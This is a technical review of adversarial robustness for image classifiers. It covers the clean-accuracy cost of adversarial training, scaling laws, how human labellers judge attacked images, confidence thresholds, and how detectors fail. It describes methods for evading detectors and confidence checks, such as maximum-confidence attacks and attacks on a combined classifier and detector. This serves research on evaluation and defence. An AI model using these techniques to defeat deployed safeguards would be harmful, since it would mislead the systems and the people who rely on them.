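*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), by contrast, proves that for a simplified type of transformer and classes that follow normal distributions, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of standard accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. The weights that best resist an attack point in a different direction from those that best separate unaltered inputs. This result is compatible with the other one from 2026, because it shows only that adversarial training can shift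 the boundary by some amount, and the other limits how large that shift can be. More data and more flexible models can therefore shrink the loss, but theory does not guarantee that they can remove it at a fixed budget.

Developers can also reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary images by accepting a weaker form of robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes probabilistic robustness, which requires a model to be right for most perturbations within the budget instead of all of them. This offers little protection against an attacker who can search for a perturbation that still fools the model.

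### The loss in published models

Papers on adversarial training usually report the robust model's clean accuracy but not that of an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the two for 186 models in the public ranking RobustBench, covering four combinations of data set and budget across three data sets. Bunzel subtracted the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture from each robust model's clean accuracy. The table also compares the models with the most accurate ordinary classifier of any design. All the figures are averages.

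| Data set and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

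The average accuracy gap to a similar architecture ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

Only 90 of the models have an exact match. For another 94, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, so Bunzel used a related one as a proxy. For example, many robust models use a very large network, WideResNet-70-16. Its proxy is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34% accurate on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably be more accurate, so the true gap is probably wider.

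On CIFAR-100, the proxies seem to err in the opposite direction. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which the paper puts 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the proxy's figure for CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10, another network in the comparison, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches is therefore more reliable than 17.5, although it covers only ten models.

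Other features of the comparison make the loss of accuracy from robustness look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust models for the L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 were trained on additional data, which would have helped an ordinary network too. On ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from an older set of trained networks, although better training recipes were available for the same architectures. Even so, no robust model beat its matched ordinary network by more than 0.4 points, and on CIFAR-10 the only ones that beat it at all were matched with a proxy.

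The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time, most clearly on ImageNet. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. The best ordinary classifier improved from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period.

For the L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the most robust model in the RobustBench ranking has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. Amini and colleagues made it in 2024 by taking a very large adversarially trained network and suppressing small variations in its internal features. The MIT network's figures were 87.3% and 44.04%. The newer model still misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary classifier, which has an accuracy of 99.5%. As of July 2026, the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024, so a more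 recent model outside the ranking may have done better.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will see far more ordinary street signs than adversarial ones. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks with extra images, robust self-training with the MIT method lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on ordinary images and raised it by 58.2 points on attacked ones. By a rough calculation, if every error is equally harmful, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of its inputs come from an attacker. Without the extra images, the break-even point is about 15%. Few systems face attacks that often, but an attacker can choose the inputs on which an error does the most damage, which may justify adversarial training at a much lower rate of attack.

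## How far more data and computing go, and when the label changes

Robust self-training with 500,000 extra images improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used up to 300 million extra images to test how far such gains can go. Their best network set a record, but they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much data and computing anyone added. They examined the altered images that fooled the network and found that some no longer matched their labels.

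### Fitting the scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources that went into training it. Bartoldson and colleagues varied three of these on CIFAR-10, at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255:

- **Network size.** They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters.
- **Amount of data.** CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make sets of 5 million to 100 million. Each network saw almost every image only once.
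- **Quality of data.** They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. Their seven generators had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

They trained with TRADES and a ten-step PGD attack, then fitted the results in three ways. The simplest was to draw a curve through the lowest loss reached at each level of computing. That curve cannot predict what better images would do, so their main formula has a separate term for each limit:

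L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

Here L is the TRADES loss on test images under attack, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the images:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Poor images therefore raise the floor E′ and reduce the share of the loss that more images can remove. The other fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula on four of the generators, and it also predicted the losses well on two others. Their third approach, which used a more complicated formula covering all seven generators, gave similar results.

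Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Computing grows with the product of network size and the number of images, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much computing.

### A record and a forecast

The scaling laws showed that earlier record-setting networks were too large and trained on too few images. Applying this finding, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An earlier model trained with the same amount of computing had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%.

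Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct, with some original CIFAR-10 images mixed in. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, up from the previous record of 71.07%.

To turn a predicted loss into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For a network of the record size, with that much data and an FID of 1.65, the formulas give a loss of 0.695 and an accuracy of 74%, very close to the measured result. Only 0.13 of that loss comes from the limited size of the network and the data set. The remaining 0.56 is the floor E′, so unlimited computing with the same generator would give an accuracy of only about 84%. A perfect generator would lower the floor to 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

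The predicted plateau near 90% therefore assumes perfect synthetic images as well as unlimited computing. It is also a long extrapolation from networks that reached 74% at best. The third approach gives a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would mean a plateau of 87%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to the plateau would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is several hundred million times as much computing as their record network needed.

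This forecast, made in 2024, covers one family of networks and one way of training them. The current record of 75.28% came from applying the method in *MeanSparse* (2024) to the same network after training, rather than from a larger training run. By the formula, an equal gain from scale would have taken four to five times as much computing. Better methods can therefore do better than the formula predicts, though this one gained less than two points. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the plateau near 90% as the state of knowledge for CIFAR-10.

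Larger networks have also done better on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists robust accuracies under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. A network with 44.5 million parameters reached 42.2%, and one with 196.5 million reached 62.3%. The larger network was also trained for longer and had a different design, so size does not explain the whole difference.

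### People look at the images that fooled the network

Bartoldson and colleagues wondered whether the plateau came from a flaw in their formulas or a problem with the attacked images themselves. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 sorted the altered versions of these images into the ten classes and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three people later did the same for the originals.

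On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the altered images that the network got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network got right, which would put average human accuracy on the whole test set at 90.46%. They concluded that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the altered images. They took the 90.46% figure as support for their scaling laws because it is so close to the predicted plateau.

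They also judged each altered image separately, counting it as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a dog where the label was "horse". The rest showed no clear object.

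This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the label, but the estimate of 10% is rough. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the original images. The network misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images even without an attack, so many were probably hard to recognise from the start. The match with the plateau may also be partly luck, since the plateau differs by three points between two versions of the formula.

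Other observations also indicate that perturbations of this size are not always harmless. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, attacked a robust combination of classifiers within 8/255 and showed two of the altered images to a lecture audience. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of the audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people could tell over 80% of the time that an image had been altered by 8/255. This second result shows only that the changes are visible, because people notice a change much more easily than they are misled by it.

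### Why 100% is the wrong target

Robust accuracy compares the network's answer with the label of the unaltered image. If an altered horse now looks like a dog, a network that answers "dog" is marked wrong because the label is still "horse". A classifier that labeled images exactly as people do would therefore score below 100%. On the images in this study, it would score about 93% if it got all 727 invalid ones wrong.

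Removing the invalid images from the test raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between them stays at about 17 percentage points. Invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures, and in the other 72% the original class is still recognisable.

No single ceiling applies to every network, because AutoAttack builds its images against the network under test. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images built against a robust network fool people more easily than those built against an ordinary one. As networks improve, a larger share of their remaining failures may therefore be invalid. The study also examined only one altered version of each image the network got wrong. Other altered versions within the budget might have changed what people saw, including versions of the 7,371 test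 images that the network got right.

The same problem affects training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. Adversarial training would teach the network to call that image a horse.

### Confident errors that people share

Bartoldson and colleagues did not report how confident their network was in its errors, but an earlier experiment on handwritten digits controlled for confidence. In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) wanted a classifier to make only mistakes that a person would also make. They trained it alongside a second network, the critic, which tried to tell adversarial images from ordinary images of the attack's target class. Training rewarded the classifier when adversarial images made against it fooled the critic. To turn a 7 into a convincing 1 for such a classifier,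 an attacker has to do something like remove the top stroke.

Matyasko and Chau also needed an attack that went further than the decision boundary, because images near it tend to keep features of the original class. Their attack takes repeated steps until the wrong class reaches a chosen probability, which they set to the network's confidence in the original image. A confidence threshold that accepted the original would therefore usually accept the altered version too.

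They attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images, each time targeting the wrong class with the nearest decision boundary. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then labelled the results in 400 batches of 25, with a different worker for each batch. The table gives the share of images that workers labelled as the attack's target class or as the original class, for a simple fully connected network and a convolutional one.

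| Training | Fully connected: target class | Fully connected: original class | Convolutional: target class | Convolutional: original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6% | 98.7% | 2.5% | 96.5% |
| Adversarial, one-step, budget 0.1 | 19.0% | 77.2% | 19.1% | 75.9% |
| Virtual adversarial | 35.1% | 59.7% | 26.8% | 67.7% |
| Margin maximisation | 60.5% | 34.5% | 81.8% | 13.2% |
| With critic | 88.0% | 9.9% | 92.3% | 6.5% |

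Virtual adversarial training penalises changes in the network's predictions without using the labels, and margin maximisation pushes decision boundaries away from the training images.

Nearly every high-confidence adversarial example against the ordinary networks was a real error, as were about three quarters of those against the adversarially trained networks. About nine in ten of those against the networks trained with a critic were not errors, because the worker saw the same digit as the network.

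The size of the change explains much of this. The attack had no perturbation budget and continued until it reached the required confidence. On the convolutional networks, the average change had an L2 norm equal to 21% of the image's own norm with ordinary training, 29% with adversarial training and 59% with the critic. A change of 59% is large enough to redraw a digit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often labels change within a fixed budget. Workers also saw only high-confidence images, so the experiment doesn't measure how much requiring high confidence contributed to the label changes. But it shows that 98% confidence in a "wrong" class can mean different things on two networks with similar clean accuracy.

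### When the class changes and the answer does not

A robust network can also make the opposite mistake, keeping the same label after the image has changed class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They found they could change the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's internal activations.

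Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for robustness within a norm can make a classifier more likely to keep its answer when the correct label changes. Their simplest example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Suppose someone draws the extra strokes of a 4 on a 1, in grey at a brightness of 0.49, just below the 0.5 cutoff. A person sees a 4, but the rounding step erases the new strokes. The network receives the same input as before and gives the same answer with the same confidence, so no confidence threshold could catch the error.

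*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to a range of defences. Its algorithm takes a test digit and searches the training set for an image of another class that lies close to it after a small rotation, shift or change of size. It then moves each pixel of the test digit towards that image by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, within the same limits. Forty people labelled altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the digit's labels were the same new class.

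| Largest change to a pixel | Success of algorithm | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The MIT group's budget of 0.3 on MNIST is therefore large enough to change which digit some images show. On the successful images at 0.3, a network trained by the MIT method agreed with people on none, while an undefended network agreed on 33%. That comparison is weak because it covers only about 21 images, and in the 2019 version of the study the undefended network also got all of them wrong. The trend across networks is more convincing, because the networks that Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often about these images.

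The clearest case is a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On 100 images altered by the algorithm within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even on images that people now read as other digits.

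Such a network can still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains few unusual digits. Its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and that this count can survive changes of 0.4 per pixel, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When they added rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than an undefended network.

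No budget removes the problem entirely. With a small budget, the network may still fail on larger changes that leave the class intact, but a budget large enough to cover those may also include changes that alter the class. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

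These studies counted labels but did not measure the networks' confidence. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) measured it on CIFAR-10 images with very large changes. The attack changes an image by at least a set L2 distance while lowering the loss for the original label, so that the network keeps that label with high confidence. An ordinary network kept the original label with about 100% confidence on every image. Five people recognised 88% of the images at a distance of 2.5 but only 8% at a distance of 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

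The attack also succeeded every time on an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy. But the five people saw only images built against the ordinary network, so images built against the robust one might have been easier to recognise. Unlike the images of Tramèr and colleagues, most of Borji's ended up showing nothing clear rather than a new class. His result supports only the narrower claim that a network can give an answer with high confidence when people can no longer see any basis for it, and that adversarial training does not prevent this.

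### Robust networks still see differently from people

Reznik and colleagues found in November 2026 that robust networks don't always make the same mistakes as people, although the crowd-worker study and the CIFAR-10 study might suggest that they do. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers would assign to different classes, each with high probability. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each one.

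The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because people had only two options and the two classifiers compared on each picture always disagreed. Exactly one of them therefore matched each human choice. The informative result is that none of the four did better than the others, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

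Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree with people more often. The pictures were not small alterations of existing photographs, so these failures fall outside the budget used in training. Many are still confident errors on pictures that people classify consistently.

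### Deciding whether a confident "error" is one

Whether a network has misclassified an altered image depends on what the image now shows, so the original label is correct only if people still see the original class.

| What people see in the altered image | Network gives the original label | Network gives a new label |
|---|---|---|
| The original class | Correct | Error |
| A new class | Error, but robust accuracy counts it as correct | Correct if people see the same class, but robust accuracy counts it as an error |
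| No clear class | No right answer, so high confidence is unjustified | No right answer, so high confidence is unjustified |

An evaluator should begin by measuring the distance between the final image and the original. It is easy to measure from the wrong image. Fort found that a 2024 attack by Jie Zhang and colleagues allowed a change of 8/255 in each of up to 20 rounds, but measured each change from the previous round's image. The total change could reach 160/255, and success at that size did not show whether the attack worked within the claimed limit of 8/255.

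The next step is to have people label the altered images without seeing the originals or the network's answers. They need enough time and a "cannot tell" option, since a forced guess can be mistaken for recognition. Mixing in unaltered images reveals how often people make mistakes even without an attack. In Borji's small trial, people recognised only 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so a single wrong answer is poor evidence that an attack changed the label.

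The rule for combining people's answers also matters. Matyasko and Chau used one worker per image, which is enough to estimate an average over 10,000 images but not to judge any single image. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least one person confidently gave the original label, even if all the others saw something else. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement to accept a new label and otherwise left the image undecided, which is the safest of the three rules for judging individual images.

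Checking every failure this way takes a lot of work, but an evaluator interested in high-confidence errors can start with the failures that pass the confidence threshold. Bartoldson and colleagues found that 28% of all failures were invalid images, but the share may be different among high-confidence failures. It could well be higher if an attack has to redraw part of an object to make a robust network confident.

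## Refusing low-confidence inputs

Some altered images no longer show any clear class, and a classifier should decline to label them. A confidence threshold lets it do this. The threshold would also stop attacks on images that still show their class, provided the network is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, argued that adversarial training has this effect. They turned the link between a low worst-case loss and rare confident errors into a general formula. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss averages at most ρ, the share of images that an attacker can turn into errors with confidence p or higher is at most

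ρ / (−ln(1 − p))

This limit approaches zero as p approaches 1. With a squared loss, it would be ρ/p², which is at least ρ at any confidence.

For real networks the limit is weak. The strongest PGD attack of 2017 made the MIT network misclassify 54.2% of CIFAR-10 images, and every error has a loss of at least 0.69. The network's average worst-case loss was therefore at least 0.38, which puts the formula's upper limit on errors at 90% confidence at 16% of images or more.

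### A threshold on the MIT network

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the MIT network classified correctly. For each image and each of the nine wrong classes, they ran PGD to make the network as confident as possible in that class, and kept the most confident result. The table shows how many images produced a wrong answer that met the confidence threshold.

| Budget | No threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
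|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Unaltered images accepted | 100% | 87–90% | 83–86% | 73–77% |

At a budget of 0.010, a 99% confidence threshold stopped every attack on the adversarially trained network. The same threshold on an ordinary network still let attacks through on 98.9% of images, so adversarial training had made confidence much more informative. But the benefit shrank as the budget approached the 8/255 (0.031) used in training. At 0.030, a 90% threshold stopped only one in seven otherwise successful attacks. A 99% threshold stopped about half, but it also refused almost a quarter of the unaltered images that the network would have classified correctly.

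These success rates are minimums. The MIT group's PGD attack had changed almost half of the network's correct answers at about this budget, compared with 34.7% here. An earlier test in Wu and colleagues' paper shows how much the choice of attack matters. A different attack found errors with 90% confidence on only 26 of 300 test images, and they inferred that the true share was probably no more than 18.7%. Their second attack found such errors on 29.7% of correctly classified images.

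They also tried to correct altered images instead of refusing them, by searching near each input for the point where the network was most confident. At a budget of 0.010, this corrected the network's answer on 94 of 352 altered images that had fooled it, but made it wrong on 27 of 8,648 that had not. The attack did not account for this search, so one that did might succeed more often.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the training budget was too large. They suggested training for high confidence only in a small region around each image, perhaps 0.01, and for low confidence outside it.

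### Ten detectors against attackers who knew about them

A confidence threshold is one of many ways to detect adversarial examples. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten others, from seven papers. Some used a second network trained to recognise adversarial images, and others looked for unusual statistics in the image or in the network's internal activations. Carlini and Wagner tested them against attackers who did not know a detector was present, attackers who knew the method but not the trained detector, and attackers who knew everything about the detector.

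Even against the first kind of attacker, six of the ten were much less effective than their developers had believed. Attackers with full knowledge could evade all ten. Against these attackers, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

One detector was a separate network that had learned to tell adversarial digits from ordinary ones. It recognised 98% of the adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score was

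(D + 1) · (largest logit of the classifier)

Here D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. The extra class gets the highest score whenever the detector flags the image, so any attack that makes the combined network output a wrong digit fools both the classifier and the detector. Their usual attack succeeded on every image, and the average L2 norm of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

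Other detectors relied on accidental properties of the data. One used the finding that adversarial digits differ from ordinary ones in the directions along which ordinary digits vary least. Those directions mostly describe the border of the image, which is nearly always black in MNIST and which attacks tend to brighten slightly. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference did not exist on CIFAR-10. Another detector estimated how closely an image's internal features resembled those of the training images in its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals.

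High-confidence examples helped attackers who could not see the trained detector. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial images against one copy of a detector and tried them on another. Low-confidence examples transferred 84% of the time and high-confidence ones 98%, though the high-confidence examples required changes to the image that were about 28% larger.

The study shows that a detector's success against existing attacks is poor evidence of security. It does not refute Wu and colleagues, because none of the ten detectors was a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network. But a confidence threshold is easier to target than most of these detectors, because confidence is already an output of the classifier and the attacker needs no combined network. Carlini and Wagner remark that confidence "can easily be controlled by an adversary".

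### Why the attacker should maximise confidence

To get past a confidence threshold, an attacker needs the model to give a single wrong class a high probability, but the usual PGD attack only lowers the probability of the correct class. Suppose one altered image gives the correct class 1% and two wrong classes 49.5% each, while another gives the correct class 5% and a single wrong class 95%. The first has the higher loss, 4.6 against 3.0, so it better meets PGD's objective, but a 90% threshold would reject it and accept the second.

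Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot designed the maximum-confidence attack for networks that refuse low-confidence inputs, in a paper submitted to ICLR 2019. It runs a separate targeted attack for each wrong class, nine for a ten-class network, and keeps the image on which the network is most confident in a wrong class. If the search is perfect and that image does not pass the threshold, no other allowed image with a wrong answer will. According to the documentation in CleverHans' *attacks module*, a perfect search gives the best possible failure rate for every threshold above 0.5.

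The attacker therefore does not need to know the threshold for any one image, since the most confident error is the best choice at any threshold. This can fail for thresholds below 50%, because a wrong class can then exceed the threshold without being the network's answer. With a threshold of 30%, an image fools the network if it gets 40% for a wrong class and 35% for the right one. The attack would instead choose an image with 45% for the wrong class and 55% for the right one, which the network classifies correctly.

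A defender measuring robustness should also combine attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. *New CleverHans Feature* illustrates this with two test images and two attacks, each of which fools the network on a different image. The best single attack gives an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both fools the network on both images. With n images and n attacks that each work on a different one, the best single attack would give an error rate of 1/n and the combination 100%. Even if repeated attempts would get attackers banned, they can often practise on their own copy of the model first.

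Some attackers may want to change only a model's confidence. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes such an attack on an image classifier, after which about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong. In one example, the network gave the label "tank" higher confidence for a pair of binoculars than for a real tank. The paper mentions lenders that approve the applicants their model is most confident about. An attacker could exploit such a system without changing any of its predictions.

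Under attack, a confidence check can be worse than no check. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tested a check that reads the internal activations of models that answer questions about images. At each of three thresholds, the attack made the accepted answers less accurate. In seven or eight of the twelve settings, they were less accurate than if the system had accepted every answer. The strictest threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images and the loosest 53%, so the harm did not come from one badly chosen threshold.

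### Training a network to be unsure

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, by David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele, takes an approach close to the one Wu and colleagues had suggested. It trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Standard adversarial training rewards high confidence in the correct class everywhere within the perturbation budget, but does not specify the network's behavior beyond it. Low confidence can sensibly extend in every direction, but high confidence in the original class cannot, because moving far enough would eventually lead to images of other classes.

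Each training step uses a batch of images, half of them unaltered. For each image in the other half, an attack looks for the allowed perturbation δ that makes the network most confident in any wrong class:

max over δ of max over k ≠ y of fₖ(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fₖ is the probability of class k and y is the correct label. This is the maximum-confidence attack, done in one search instead of one per class.

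The network then trains on the altered image with a target that depends on the size of the change. The target mixes the correct label, with weight λ, and an even spread over all K classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

With ten classes, the target probabilities are:

| Largest pixel change, as a share of ε | Correct class | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 41.4% | 6.5% |
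| 20% | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The target drops steeply near the original image and is almost flat from half the budget onward. At the edge of the budget, the network should give every class the same probability, and Stutz and colleagues hoped this behavior would extend to larger changes and other norms. On a series of images that blend a handwritten 2 into a 7, their network's confidence fell quickly between the two digits. A network with standard adversarial training remained confident throughout, even on blends that made no sense.

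They set the threshold on 1,000 unaltered images, without looking at any attacks, so that it accepted 99% of the correct answers. The threshold was about 0.6 on SVHN. They allowed the other networks in their comparison to refuse inputs in the same way.

They measured the result as thresholded error. A version of an image passes if the network's confidence in its prediction is above the threshold, and the unaltered image counts as an allowed version. Thresholded error is the number of test images with at least one allowed version that passes and is misclassified, divided by the number with at least one allowed version that passes. If 950 of 1,000 images have a version that passes and 380 have a misclassified version that passes, the thresholded error is 380/950, or 40%.

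This measure does not penalize a network for refusing an altered image. A network that refused every altered image would score almost perfectly, even though an attacker could make it refuse any image by altering it. That may be acceptable when a person can look at the refused images, but it is dangerous if the attacker's goal is to make a car ignore a stop sign.

### Two points that adversarial training must confuse

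Stutz and colleagues give a small example in which their method can be accurate but standard adversarial training cannot. The only possible inputs are x = 0, which belongs to class 2, and x = ε, which belongs to class 1. Suppose the first occurs 70% of the time. A classifier can reach perfect accuracy by learning both labels.

Under standard adversarial training, the attack can move each input onto the other, so the network is trained to give both labels a high probability at both points. The best compromise is to give class 2 a probability of 70% everywhere. The network then misclassifies every input at x = ε, which is 30% of all inputs. Leaving half the training inputs unaltered does not help, because the altered inputs from x = 0 still outweigh the unaltered ones at x = ε.

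The calibrated method gives the altered inputs a target split equally between the two classes, because they have moved by the full ε. At x = ε, the 30% of inputs that are unaltered all count towards class 1, and the 70% that are altered count half towards each class. Class 1 therefore gets 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. At x = 0, class 2 gets 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, so the network classifies both points correctly.

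Stutz and colleagues' example demonstrates only accuracy, although they present it as a case of both robustness and accuracy. An input moved from 0 to ε is identical to a genuine input at ε, so no threshold can refuse one and accept the other. The moved input has also changed class, as in the example of the striped line. Their example shows that standard adversarial training can lose accuracy when its budget extends across a class boundary, and that an even target avoids it.

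### Results on attacks the network had not seen

The table compares the thresholded error of the calibrated method with that of standard adversarial training, which left half the images in each batch unaltered. Both methods used only L∞ perturbations in training, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other data sets.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, calibrated | SVHN, standard | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
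|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| L∞, training budget | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, larger budget | 100.0% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1 | 24.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| A few pixels | 23.9% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border only | 73.7% | 0.2% | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

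The larger L∞ budget was 0.4 on MNIST and 0.06 on the others. The L2 limits were 3 and 2, and the L1 limits were 18 and 24. Of the last two attacks, one could change up to 15 or 10 pixels by any amount, and the other could change every pixel in a border two or three pixels wide.

On MNIST, when the perturbation budget was raised from 0.3 to 0.4, error rose from 1.7% to 100% for standard adversarial training, but only from 7.4% to 11.9% for the calibrated method. Refusal suits this case well because, as Tramèr and colleagues found, changes of 0.4 can turn some digits into others. A network that keeps its original answer will therefore sometimes be wrong, and declining to answer avoids this.

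The calibrated method was also more accurate than standard adversarial training on unaltered images. Without a confidence threshold, its error on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, the calibrated network did worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack it had trained on, with an error of 68.4% compared with 62.7%. Doubling the attack's perturbation budget raised both methods' errors above 90%. A TRADES network had errors of 43.5% at the training budget and 81.0% at double the budget, but the comparison is not entirely fair because it had about ten times as many parameters as the calibrated network. Accepting 98% or 95% of the correctly classified unaltered images, instead of 99%, reduced the errors only slightly.

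Two older detectors did much worse. Both look for unusual internal features, and one is the neighbour-distance detector that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already broken. At the training budget on CIFAR-10, their errors were 94.1% and 99.0%, even though the attacks targeted only the classifier.

### How far to trust these figures

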